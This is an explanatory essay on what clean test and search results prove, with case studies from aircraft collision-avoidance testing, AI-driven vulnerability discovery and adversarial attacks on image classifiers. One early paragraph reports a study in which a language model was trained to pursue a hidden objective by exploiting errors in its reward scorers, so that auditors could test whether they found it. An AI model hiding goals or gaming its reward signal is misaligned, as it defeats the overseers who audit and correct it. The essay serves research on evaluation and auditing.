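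A fuzzer can also execute a fault and still miss it. If a mutant returns a wrong number without crashing, a fuzzer that checks only for crashes will record a pass. Mutation analysis counts this as a miss, which code coverage would not reveal. Gopinath and colleagues found hardly any use of mutation analysis in research on evaluating fuzzers, and the one published exception they knew of was a short paper about fuzzing Bitcoin's software.

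In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Roland Zimmermann, Wieland Brendel and colleagues developed a test for attacks on neural networks. They slightly modify a network to guarantee that every test image has an adversarial example, then run the attack on the modified network. If the attack fails there, it is too weak, and its failure on the original network is weak evidence that the network is robust. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke those defences passed it.

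People have since used planted behaviours to test audits of language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it. The fourth team, which did not find it, could only query the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data. The experiment is a useful demonstration, but it tested one planted behaviour and four teams with unequal access, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often audits in general find hidden behaviours.

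### From a count to detection power

The binomial bound can also be applied to the search instead of the system. A search with detection power D finds all of n independently planted failures with probability Dⁿ, so if it finds them all, the lower limit on D at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n). A search that finds 59 out of 59 planted failures therefore has a power of at least 95%, at the same confidence. If it misses one, the tester needs 93 planted failures in total to support the same claim.

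Smaller counts support much weaker claims. The best possible result on an ARCH-COMP requirement, ten successes in ten attempts, shows only that the power is at least 74%, while no successes in ten shows only that it is at most 26%. DTFal's 33 successes on 37 requirements would show a power of at least 77% if those requirements were a random sample and the tool had not been tuned to them.

If a tester runs a search ten times on one requirement, the results measure how much finding that particular failure depends on luck, but not how well the search would find other failures.

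To measure how often its optimiser finds collapses that exist, the market team would need to plant many different ones. It might make one trading program sell everything when a message arrives late, and another stop trading after a sudden loss. Each planted collapse needs a separate search with the full budget of 10,000 runs, because a longer search could find more. Searching for 59 planted collapses would therefore take up to 590,000 runs. The planted collapses must also be a random sample of the kind that the claim is about. If they all involve late messages, the result doesn't show how often the optimiser finds collapses that start with a large sell order.

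### From detection power to the probability that a failure exists

With an estimate of D, Bayes' theorem shows how much a clean search should change someone's mind. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the system has a failure of the stated kind. If it has one, the search comes back clean with probability 1 − D. If it has none, the search is certain to come back clean. The probability that a failure exists despite the clean search is therefore

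π(1 − D) / [π(1 − D) + (1 − π)].

With π = 0.3 and D = 0.8, this is 0.06/0.76, or about 0.08. With D = 0.1, it would be about 0.28, so the search would hardly have lowered the probability from 0.3.

Like Zhang and Arcaini's confidence measure, the 0.08 concerns whether a failure exists, not how often the system fails. To draw any conclusion about p, the tester would also need to know how likely failures of this kind are under the disturbance model.

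Repeating a search helps less when it keeps missing the same failures. If every attempt has an independent 80% chance of finding the failure, a second clean search lowers the probability that one exists from 0.08 to about 0.017. If the search instead always finds four fifths of such failures and never finds the rest, because the margin misleads it as in the decoy, its average power is still 0.8 and the first clean search again gives 0.08. Further clean searches then leave the probability unchanged. The competition results contain examples of both patterns. Running a different tool is often more useful than running the same one again, as the steam condenser shows.

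### Severity

Some statisticians prefer to judge evidence without assigning a prior probability to the claim. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo does this with a severity requirement in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). Her requirement is that data support a claim only if it has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false.

If a search finds no failures of a stated kind, its severity as a test of the claim that the system has none equals its detection power. A search with a power of 0.95 is a severe test of this claim. The descent in the decoy does not test the claim, because it would have found nothing whether or not the failures existed.

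A claim about frequency can also pass a severe test. The claim that p is below 0.0003 passes one if 10,000 random tests produce no failures. The market team cannot say that its 10,000 directed runs were a severe test of this claim, because nobody knows how likely the optimiser would have been to find a collapse if p had been higher.

Severity describes the test and does not give the probability that the claim is true. If nine in ten systems of some type contain a failure, and a search with a power of 0.8 finds none in one of them, the probability that this system has a failure is still about 64%. A tester with good records on similar systems should use them to set a prior. Without such records, the tester would have to invent a prior, so severity has the advantage of not needing one.

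### Whether planted failures are easier to find

These calculations depend on the planted failures resembling natural ones. Gopinath and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this for the bugs in existing fuzzing benchmarks. Engineers who plant bugs by hand follow their own ideas about what bugs look like and where they occur. Automatic tools can plant bugs only where their analysis can reach. Bugs taken from real programs avoid both problems, but someone has already found them, so a benchmark of such bugs favours tools that find what testers already know how to find.

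Earlier testing makes the difference larger. If developers have already run AFL and fixed the bugs it found, the remaining natural bugs are the ones it missed. Newly planted bugs have not been filtered this way, so AFL would probably find more of them.

Gopinath and colleagues reply that mutation analysis avoids human bias because it makes every small change of certain types throughout the program. They also rely on the coupling effect, a finding that tests which detect simple faults will very probably detect complex ones too. They cite theory and studies of real software in support.

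This is a good answer to the worry that people plant the wrong sorts of coding mistake, but it is less convincing for rare failures. A one-character change can make a program fail on half of its inputs or on one in a billion, so a small planted change may be easier to find than the bugs that remain after years of testing. The coupling effect also concerns faults in code, and the simulated market could collapse even if every trading program did exactly what its designers intended.

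A tester can partly correct for earlier testing by running the planted failures through the same earlier tests. Suppose a team plants 200 failures and its usual tests find 150. A new search then finds all of those 150 and 20 of the remaining 50. The search found 85% of all the planted failures but only 40% of those the usual tests missed, and natural failures in a well-tested system are more like the ones that were missed. If the probability that the system has a failure was 0.3 before the search, finding nothing lowers it to 0.06 using the 85% detection rate, but only to 0.20 using the 40% rate.

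Testers can also measure how hard a planted failure is to find, for example by counting how many random runs trigger it, as Kundu and colleagues did for many of their benchmarks. If random testing finds most of the planted failures in a few dozen runs, a high score is little evidence that a search can find failures that occur once in a million runs. Different people should plant the failures and configure the search, since one person doing both might plant failures where the search already looks.

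If planted failures are easier to find, a search that misses them is even worse at finding natural ones. The objection therefore does not undermine the negative results of such tests, including those of the 11 evaluations that failed the test by Zimmermann and colleagues. It applies only to high scores, which show how well a search finds the failures somebody thought to plant.

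## Adaptive stress testing of aircraft systems and its disturbance model

Researchers first applied AST to ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners already carry. Many of the searches found no failure, although the system can certainly fail. The researchers had a disturbance model learned from real air traffic, which most users of directed search lack.

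### The reward

AST treats a simulation as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state, the chosen action and chance. The search program makes the decisions, and its action at each step is a disturbance. Lee and colleagues define its reward as follows:

- At each step before the end, it receives the logarithm of the likelihood of the chosen disturbance.
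- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a constant that is zero or more.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −d, where d is the miss distance, such as how close two aircraft came to each other.

Adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the failing run with the highest total follows the most likely path. The severity of the failure does not affect this ranking.

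For this to work, the rewards at the end of a run have to outweigh the log-likelihoods. Suppose the constant for a failure is zero. A failing path with a likelihood of 10^−18 has a total of about −41. A safe path with a likelihood of 10^−6 that misses by 500 feet has a total of about −514, so the failing path ranks higher. If the tester measures d in nautical miles, the same miss counts as only 0.08, and the safe path ranks higher with a total of about −14. The program returns only the path with the highest total, so even a perfect search would then return a safe path and show no failure.

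In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) multiply their miss distance by 100 to keep the log-likelihood from dominating.

### Random tests inside the tree search

The FAA supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program with hidden internal state. Lee and colleagues therefore had the search choose random seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator, instead of the disturbances themselves. The same series of seeds always produces the same run, so the search can return to an earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led there. Seeds picked uniformly at random produce disturbances drawn from P.

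The tree search limits how many different seeds it tries at each branching point. With the ACAS X settings, the limit after N visits is about 0.5 × N^0.85, or about 320 opening seeds in a search of 2,000 runs. Whenever the program adds a new opening seed, it picks the rest of that run's seeds at random, because the tree does not yet extend beyond the new opening. These runs are therefore complete draws from P, and when they occur depends only on the number of runs so far, not on their results.

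A search with these settings that finds no failures thus contains about 320 random tests, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability for that starting situation is below about 0.9%. Treating all 2,000 runs as random tests would lower this bound to 0.15%, but the other runs reuse openings that the search selected from earlier results.

Lee and colleagues cite a proof that this type of tree search converges to the best path as the number of runs grows without limit. The proof does not cover a search that stops after 2,000 runs. The failures could lie around the most likely path, in a region so narrow that no run has entered it. A finite search that finds no failures therefore does not even bound the likelihood of the most likely failure path.

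### The likelihood of a path and the probability of failure

One near collision that AST found has a reported likelihood of 5.3 × 10^−18. This is a probability density, because the disturbances vary continuously and any exact path has a probability of zero. The density also depends on the units. If vertical speed contributes to the density at each of the encounter's 36 one-second steps, changing from feet per second to metres per second would multiply the density by 3.28^36, raising it to about 20. Densities can rank paths of the same length, but they are not the probability that an encounter happens.

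Even when paths do have probabilities, the most likely failure can account for very little of p. Suppose a flight lasts 50 seconds, with a 1% chance of a gust in each second. The aircraft fails if gusts arrive in both of the first two seconds and at no other time, or if exactly three gusts arrive at any time. The two-gust path has a probability of about 0.006%, which is 99 times that of any three-gust path. But there are 19,600 three-gust paths, and together they have a probability of about 1.2%.

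A perfect AST search would return the two-gust path, but fixing that failure would barely change p. Moss (2021) says in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* that assessing risk requires a distribution over failures, and treats this as a next step beyond finding likely failures.

### Near collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft. They drew the starting positions, speeds and headings from a statistical model of US air traffic built from radar data. The search kept each start fixed and varied how the pilots flew when they were not following the system's instructions. With 2,000 runs per encounter, it found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100. They also searched another 100 encounters, in which three aircraft converged on one point from equally spaced directions. With 1,000 runs per encounter, the search found near mid-air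 collisions in 25.

Lee and colleagues write that when a search of an encounter found no near collision, it was uncertain whether the algorithm had missed one or whether none could be reached from that starting point.

This caution was justified. They separately compared tree search with random sampling on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods the same computing time. Random sampling found no near collisions at any of the time limits they tried. Tree search found near collisions in more encounters as they allowed more time, so some of its searches that found none at shorter limits had probably missed one.

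The 18% is not a failure rate either. In about 6 million encounters from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision about once in every 5,700. The search's success rate was about a thousand times as high. This ratio is rough because the versions and simulations differed, but a large gap is unsurprising because the search was directed toward failures.

Because the 100 starts were a random sample, they can be used to estimate how often the search finds a near collision. At 95% confidence, it would find one from between about 11% and 27% of such starts. If none of the 100 searches had found one, that share would have been below 3% at the same confidence.

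If the detection power were known, this would also limit p, since a system can fail only in encounters from which a failure is reachable. If the search found reachable failures half the time on average, 100 clean searches would put the share of such encounters, and therefore p, below about 6%. A single random run from each of the 100 starts would put p below 3% if all were clean, so the 200,000 runs of the directed searches would give a weaker bound than 100 random tests.

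The searches were more useful for showing how failures arise. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, so in a three-aircraft encounter each can receive conflicting messages from the other two. AST found cases in which all three then received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this rare problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

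### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

Random tests can show which of two systems fails less often without a precise estimate of either rate. The difference between their failure probabilities is

P(only ACAS X fails) − P(only TCAS fails).

Disturbances that make both systems fail cancel out when the systems are compared. Differential adaptive stress testing (DAST) therefore searches for encounters in which only one system fails, with a separate search for each system. It runs two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one for each system. The reward is higher when the tested system fails or comes close to failing, and lower when the other system does. The reward also includes the log-likelihoods of both paths.

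In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for near collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. Each search made 3,000 runs and took three hours on one processor. They kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each search and found 28 with a near collision, from 10 different starting conditions. In one, ACAS X acted too late for aircraft approaching at high vertical speed. ACAS X generally alerts later than TCAS, which reduces the number of unnecessary alerts.

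When Lee and colleagues reversed the roles, they found 39 such paths from 22 different starts. They call it reassuring that the result agrees with earlier random-sampling studies, which also found ACAS X safer.

Starts are a better basis for comparison than paths, because the ten paths from one search can be near copies. If the search were equally likely to succeed in both directions, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the search succeeds more easily against TCAS.

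If none of the searches against ACAS X had found a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on their success rate would have been about 0.11%, compared with an observed rate of 0.8% against TCAS. Searches that find no failures can therefore support a comparison between two systems at equal search budget, even though they do not bound either system's failure probability.

However, the tester can conclude that ACAS X fails less often only by assuming that the search has similar detection power against both systems. Lee and colleagues had been reporting their findings to the ACAS X developers. If the developers fixed the kinds of failure that AST finds, later searches would find fewer failures in ACAS X even if other kinds remained.

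The failures found must also represent similar amounts of probability under P. Equal budgets do not ensure this, and neither does the log-likelihood term in the reward, for the reason the gust example shows.

P must also describe the surroundings of both systems equally well. The simulator gives pilots the same response delay with either system. If pilots responded faster to ACAS X because it gives fewer unnecessary alerts, the comparison would understate its advantage.

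The tester's choices can also favour one system. In the search for failures specific to ACAS X, Lee and colleagues heavily penalised paths in which a pilot accelerated hard against the system's instructions, because the developers already knew about these failures and wanted to see others. But if ACAS X copes worse than TCAS with such pilots, the comparison would largely miss the difference.

Two runs with the same seed can still have different disturbances. Once the systems give different instructions, the simulated aircraft reach different states, and the same seed can then produce different pilot behaviour. A single pair of runs therefore does not prove that the instructions alone caused the different outcomes.

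### Clean results in related studies

Moss and colleagues tested software that turns a list of waypoints and winds into a detailed flight path. A run failed if the length of a predicted turn disagreed too much with the turn's angle and radius. They made 5,000 runs with each of four methods:

| Method | Runs with a failure |
|---|---|
| Random routes from a navigation database | 0 |
| Random waypoints and winds from the simulator's disturbance model | 5 |
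| Cross-entropy method | 24 |
| AST | 4,394 |

If the database routes were independent draws, finding no failures among them puts the failure probability for such routes below 0.06%. The five failures in the simulator suggest a rate of about 0.1%. These results are compatible because the routes came from different distributions. An expert had chosen the distance and direction between simulated waypoints, and many of the failures occurred when the simulator produced the same waypoint twice in a row. AST's 88% does not estimate the failure rate under either distribution. After about 500 runs, AST began to exploit failures it had already found, and some of the resulting cases may differ only slightly.

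The clean result from the database is therefore useful evidence about routes like those in the database, but it does not cover routes in which a dispatcher accidentally enters a waypoint twice.

In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei tested a neural network that keeps aircraft apart by advising them on speed. Each simulation had 30 aircraft on two crossing routes. The search program controlled up to five of them and had learned to bring them close to other aircraft. For comparison, Guo and colleagues had the same number of aircraft choose at random whether to slow down, hold speed or speed up.

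Each of these experiments produced conflicts, but not always of every kind. In one experiment, the search program controlled two aircraft, and two others had lost communication. Over 200 simulations, the trained program caused no conflicts between the two aircraft without communication, while random actions caused about one. This difference could easily be chance, but the program was also not rewarded for such conflicts, since its reward depended only on how close the aircraft it controlled came to others.

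The reward contained no likelihood term, and the random actions did not model real traffic, so even the conflict counts from random actions do not show how often the network would fail in service.

Defining the failure set is especially difficult when many agents interact. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a genetic algorithm that repeatedly modifies promising test conditions, such as the agents' starting positions, to lower the agents' total reward. The paper defines a coordination failure as one that arises from incompatible choices between agents, not from one agent's inability to act well alone. Either problem can lower the total reward, so a low reward does not show that coordination failed. A search that finds no low rewards could also miss agents that obstruct each other but still collect enough reward to pass.

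### Errors in the disturbance model

A search can find only failures that come from the disturbances the tester includes. In the ACAS X studies, the sensors had no noise and every pilot obeyed the system's instructions, responding to the first after exactly five seconds and to later ones usually after three. A search could not have found a near collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored an instruction, however long it ran. The model could also overestimate how likely failures are. It left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before the first instruction, so Lee and colleagues expect sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft to be even rarer than the model predicts.

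The FAA results they reproduce show how strongly failure rates depend on the set of encounters. LLCEM is the radar-based traffic model used in the two-aircraft searches, and the other two are also sets of simulated encounters.

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | TCAS near collisions per 10,000 | ACAS X near collisions per 10,000 | Reduction with ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 6 million | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
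| SAVAL | 75 million | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

The same version of ACAS X failed more than 100 times as often on SA01 as on LLCEM. It was safer than TCAS on all three sets, but by varying amounts. These rates are per encounter, so converting them to rates per flight hour would require knowing how often such encounters occur.

The total variation distance δ between P and the real distribution is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of disturbance sequences. Since the failures form one such set, the real failure probability is at most p + δ. About 6,000 clean random tests put p below 0.0005 at 95% confidence. If δ is 0.01, the limit on the real failure probability is 0.0105, which is 21 times as high. A million more clean tests would still leave that limit above 0.01.

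Small errors can also accumulate over a run. If P is wrong by up to 0.001 at each of 50 steps, δ for the whole run can reach about 0.05.

A tester who knows what the model leaves out can often do better. Suppose pilots ignore the system's instructions in 1% of real encounters, and P is correct for the rest. With no further information, the tester has to allow for a failure in every one of those encounters. But suppose separate random tests with unresponsive pilots put their failure probability below 5%. They then add at most 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, and the overall limit is about 0.001. (Each of the two limits may be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.)

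If P includes every real disturbance but gets some likelihoods wrong, a limit on the ratio of real likelihood to likelihood under P can be more useful than δ. For example, if no sequence is more than three times as likely in reality as under P, the limit of 0.0005 rises only to 0.0015. The ratio has no finite limit if P leaves out a real disturbance.

The market team's disturbance model includes single agents suddenly withdrawing, but not a shared data feed failing and making many withdraw at once. If such a failure would cause a collapse, neither the optimiser nor any number of random tests drawn from this model would find it.

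## Long clean records ended by a different searcher

Software tests can also omit the conditions that expose a failure. A fuzzer cannot find a flaw in code that none of its inputs reach, and some widely used programs have carried such flaws through years of fuzzing. Other old flaws were in code that the tests did reach. Many were found only when someone searched differently.

### Code that no test reached

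A library runs only when another program calls it, so a programmer who wants to fuzz one writes a fuzz target, a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to particular functions. Functions that no target calls remain untested however long the fuzzer runs.

Google (2024) reported that its OSS-Fuzz team used a language model to write new fuzz targets for projects that already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. The new targets reached more code in 272 projects (in one, 5,434 lines instead of 77) and exposed 26 new vulnerabilities.

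One of these was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Google believes that the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that the existing human-written targets could not have found it. If so, every hᵢ in the earlier campaigns was zero for this flaw, as in the decoy.

### Code that the tests had executed

A test can run faulty code without exposing the fault. In cJSON, a library for the JSON data format, one of the new targets found a vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written target. Google explains that the same lines can behave differently under different settings, which a count of executed lines does not show.

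A flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many video services rely on, went undetected through much heavier testing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes this flaw and others that Anthropic found with a language model it had not released to the public. The mistake in FFmpeg dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. FFmpeg numbers the slices that make up a video frame, but it also uses one of the possible numbers to mean "no slice". The two meanings conflict and the program crashes only when a frame has more than 65,000 slices, far more than the handful that real videos use.

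According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic does not explain how it counted, and the figure may represent little testing. FFmpeg processes a high-definition frame as 8,160 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, so if the line runs once per block, five million executions amount to about 25 seconds of video. Even five million separate files might not have exposed the flaw. Each additional slice mostly repeats code that the fuzzer has already covered, so coverage feedback would hardly have steered the search towards frames with tens of thousands of slices.

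Mythos Preview had the source code and a running copy of the program. In a typical attempt, it read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to check. Reading code can reveal that two parts of a program use a number inconsistently, even if almost no input would trigger the inconsistency. Anthropic ran the model several hundred times on FFmpeg for roughly $10,000 and also found other vulnerabilities.

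The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. At that rate, a single run would probably have found nothing.

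### Repeated searches of OpenSSL and curl

After Google found an old flaw in OpenSSL, another searcher found more. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists 12 more flaws from 27 January 2026 and credits all of them to researchers at AISLE, a company that looks for flaws with an AI system (one jointly with an outside researcher). *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's claim that three of the flaws date from 1998 to 2000 and that fuzzers had spent millions of processor-hours on OpenSSL. If those dates are right, the three flaws were in the code throughout Google's campaign with the new targets.

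OpenSSL does not give the flaws' ages, but exactly three of the 12 affect version 1.0.2, the oldest version named in these entries, which fits the claim. It rates all three low in severity. The only flaw it rates high affects version 3.0 and later, so the worst flaw was not one of the oldest. AISLE had already reported three other OpenSSL flaws in September 2025, including one that was 15 years old.

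The record is more complete for curl, a program for transferring data that has over 20 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the results of searches even when they find little. The project had used fuzzers and other automatic checks for years, and AI tools had recently led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in 8 to 10 months. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The scan produced five claimed vulnerabilities, of which curl's security team confirmed one, of low severity. It found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, in which a program misuses the computer's memory. Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that he saw no evidence that Mythos was notably better at finding problems than earlier tools.

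Stenberg wrote in the same post that curl still had more vulnerabilities to find. Seven weeks later, a new version of curl fixed 18, a record for the project, as Stenberg (2026) reported in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*. AISLE had reported six of them, including one from March 2001 that was almost certainly in the code Mythos had scanned. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* lists four of the 18 as medium in severity and the rest as low. According to Stenberg's release notes, one of the medium ones was a double-free, a memory-safety error in which a program releases the same memory twice. If that error was already in the code in May, the scan missed it too.

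Further searches kept finding vulnerabilities. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, apparently with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reports one confirmed vulnerability among them. The release planned for 14 October was to fix another 22 vulnerabilities, one of them "rather significant" (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, put the total for the year so far at 81.

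These counts are not strictly comparable, because the project raised its requirements for calling something a low-severity vulnerability during the year. In the terms used for simulations, it made the failure set smaller. Such a change can make a program's record look cleaner even if nobody has improved the code.

Stenberg suggests that a sharp drop in the median age of newly reported vulnerabilities may mean the stream of reports is nearing its end. In June the median was still over six years. A drop would be good evidence that current methods had found the old flaws they can find, but it could happen even if many old flaws remained that none of these methods can find.

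### Defences for image classifiers

Researchers who defend image classifiers against adversarial examples had already seen many clean or nearly clean results overturned. A paper proposing a defence usually reports the classifier's accuracy under attack, the share of test images it still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to alter each one. The attack is a directed search for errors, so a weak one makes the defence look strong.

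Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-evaluated nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' developers claimed, without proof, that they withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that they removed or distorted the slope that gradient attacks follow but left adversarial examples in place. Athalye and colleagues recovered a usable slope by approximating it, averaging over the defence's random choices or restating the problem. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, but could not reduce the accuracy claimed for the remaining two defences.

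For four of the seven, they give accuracy under both the developers' attack and their own:

| Defence | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser encoding of pixel values, with training on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image before classification | over 60% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more typical images | 46% | 9% |
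| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |

The developers of the resizing defence considered a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible", so their result was limited by what they believed a searcher could do.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is not working properly. One is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where the attack does not. Another is that the attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit. Every classifier must fail when changes are unlimited, so the tester knows, without planting any failures, that the attack missed some.

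By 2020, the developers of nearly all defences had designed attacks specifically against them, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of all 13 recent defences they examined, using only well-known techniques. They contacted the developers of all 13, and all but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked.

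They found that many of the original attacks had optimised the wrong quantity. The margin in the decoy is lowest where the system fails, but the score these attacks optimised was a poor guide to whether the classifier would fail. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore have reached the best possible score without finding an adversarial example, and more computing time would not have solved this.

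Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the design of such attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly disputes this with a tool that assembles attacks from common building blocks. Of the 24 defences tested, the tool produced clearly stronger attacks than the best standard tool on 10, and similar or stronger attacks on the other 14.

### How often later searches overturn clean results

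Any one of these cases is enough to prove that a clean result can depend on the searcher. Estimating how often a new searcher overturns a clean result is much harder, because people mostly publish searches that find something. An engineer who searches an old library with a new tool and finds nothing seldom writes about it.

The FFmpeg and OpenBSD flaws were selected in several stages. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found, and Anthropic withheld the details of the others. The researchers chose a few particularly interesting flaws from those they could discuss. In a later update, Anthropic reported that the numbers dropped steeply at each stage between finding a candidate and fixing it, and attributed this to the human work involved. Which flaws were published therefore depended partly on how much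 time developers had.

The classifier studies are better in this respect because they state how many defences they examined. Athalye and colleagues weakened seven out of nine and reported the two that held, which gives a real rate, but only for a small group from one conference. Tramèr and colleagues weakened all 13 of theirs, which would put the rate above 79% at 95% confidence if the defences were a random sample. They did not drop any because of its result, but they had picked defences that clearly illustrated some concept and left out ones they expected to fail in the same way. The 79% therefore doesn't apply to published defences in general.

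For software, a benchmark that Carlini and colleagues report comes closest to measuring how often a new searcher finds failures where an earlier one found none. They ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects that OSS-Fuzz already tests. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, caused a crash at no more than about 275 entry points, and Mythos Preview did so at about 600. Even if those 600 included all of Opus 4.6's, at least 325 were entry points where Opus 4.6 had found nothing. Mythos Preview therefore overturned about 5% to 9% of Opus 4.6's clean results. This rate comes from one run of each model on Anthropic's own test, and it does not show how often a new method would overturn a result based on years of fuzzing.

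### Old flaws and ordinary use

Finding an old flaw disproves the claim that the program had none, but it does not show that the program fails often. If someone had treated the five million hits in FFmpeg as random tests and put the failure probability below 0.00006%, the inference would have been invalid for the reasons given earlier. The figure might well be correct for ordinary video, though, because real frames have far fewer than 65,000 slices.

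The OpenSSL flaw from 2024 is probably even rarer in practice. OpenSSL (2024) rated its severity low because the crash requires unusual parameters for an encryption method. In all the relevant protocols it knew of, users either cannot supply their own parameters or must use a format that cannot express the harmful ones. OpenSSL considered it unlikely that any vulnerable application existed. Many of the 12 flaws from January 2026 also require features that few applications use.

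Flaws that survive for decades are likely to be rare in ordinary use, because users tend to run into the common ones and report them. If each of curl's 20 billion installations made one transfer a day, a flaw that broke one transfer in a billion would break 20 transfers a day. A flaw that nobody reports for 25 years must be much rarer than that, or have effects that users don't notice. The second possibility is serious for security flaws, since a program can expose data without crashing. Stenberg observes that the bugs AI tools find tend to be ones no user ever ran into.

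The classifier whose accuracy fell to 9% in the table still classified 95% of unaltered images correctly. The 9% is the share of images it classified correctly despite deliberate attempts to cause an error. That number matters to someone who expects such attempts, but it does not estimate how often the classifier would misclassify the images people normally give it.

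## Stating the result of a search that found nothing

Many of the overturned results would have remained true if people had stated them more narrowly. Automated tools did run FFmpeg's faulty line without detecting a problem, and the Mythos scan of curl did produce only one confirmed vulnerability. A defensible claim states only that a specific searcher, with a specific budget, searched a specific set of disturbances and found no failure to meet a specific requirement.

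*Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) comes close to this form. It describes a falsifier for neural networks and tests it on 450 problems from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. The paper states that each search stops after at most 60 seconds, and that finding no failure in that time does not guarantee that the network is safe. It also gives the total running time, about 4.5 hours. If the searches ran one after another, at most about 270 of the 450 could have run for the full 60 seconds.

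### What each part of the claim lets a reader check

Suppose the market team starts again with 1,000 trading agents. It is looking for cascading collapses, in which one agent's selling triggers another's until prices have fallen by more than 20% within ten simulated minutes. Each run simulates one trading day, with the same disturbances as before.

The team has to identify the searcher by giving the method, its version and its settings, so that someone else can repeat the search or recognise a known weakness. For example, a reader who learns that the team used simulated annealing with small steps will ask whether the search got stuck in a local minimum. The team should also list the settings it tried and dropped. If one of them produced a collapse that the team blamed on a bug in the simulator, readers will want to judge for themselves whether a bug was the cause.

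The number of runs in a search means little without a comparison. If the same optimiser usually takes 2,000 runs to find a collapse in similar markets, then 500 runs without finding one are only weak evidence that this market doesn't collapse.

The result needs to state the range of each disturbance as well as its name. If the team delayed messages by up to half a second, and the exchange's own records contain a delay of four seconds, the search left out something that has already happened. The requirement needs to be stated just as precisely, because under the team's definition a fall of 19% meets it, and so does a fall of 30% spread over an hour.

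The report must also account for runs that never finished. Suppose 12 of 6,012 random runs crashed the simulator and the team dropped them. A collapse produces a flood of orders that might overload the simulator, so all 12 dropped runs could be collapses. Counting them as failures raises the upper limit on p from 0.05% to about 0.32%.

### The chance that one more search succeeds

A team that repeats the whole search and finds nothing each time can bound s, the chance that a single search with its full budget finds a failure. The chance that R independent searches all find nothing is (1 − s)ᴿ. The binomial bound therefore applies with whole searches in place of runs, and s is below 1 − 0.05^(1/R) with 95% confidence, or about 3/R when R is large. For 28 clean searches, the limit is about 10%.

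The searches have to be independent, so each needs its own random seed and none may use the results of another. An optimiser that makes no random choices and always starts from the same point will run the same search 28 times. The searches also need the same settings. If the team adjusts the optimiser after the tenth search, the limit applies only to the average of the versions it used, and it's no longer clear which version "one more search" would use.

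If s were at the 10% limit, another 28 searches would have about a 95% chance of finding a collapse. The limit can help the team decide whether to run one more search of the same kind, but it is little help in predicting what a determined searcher could find with many attempts.

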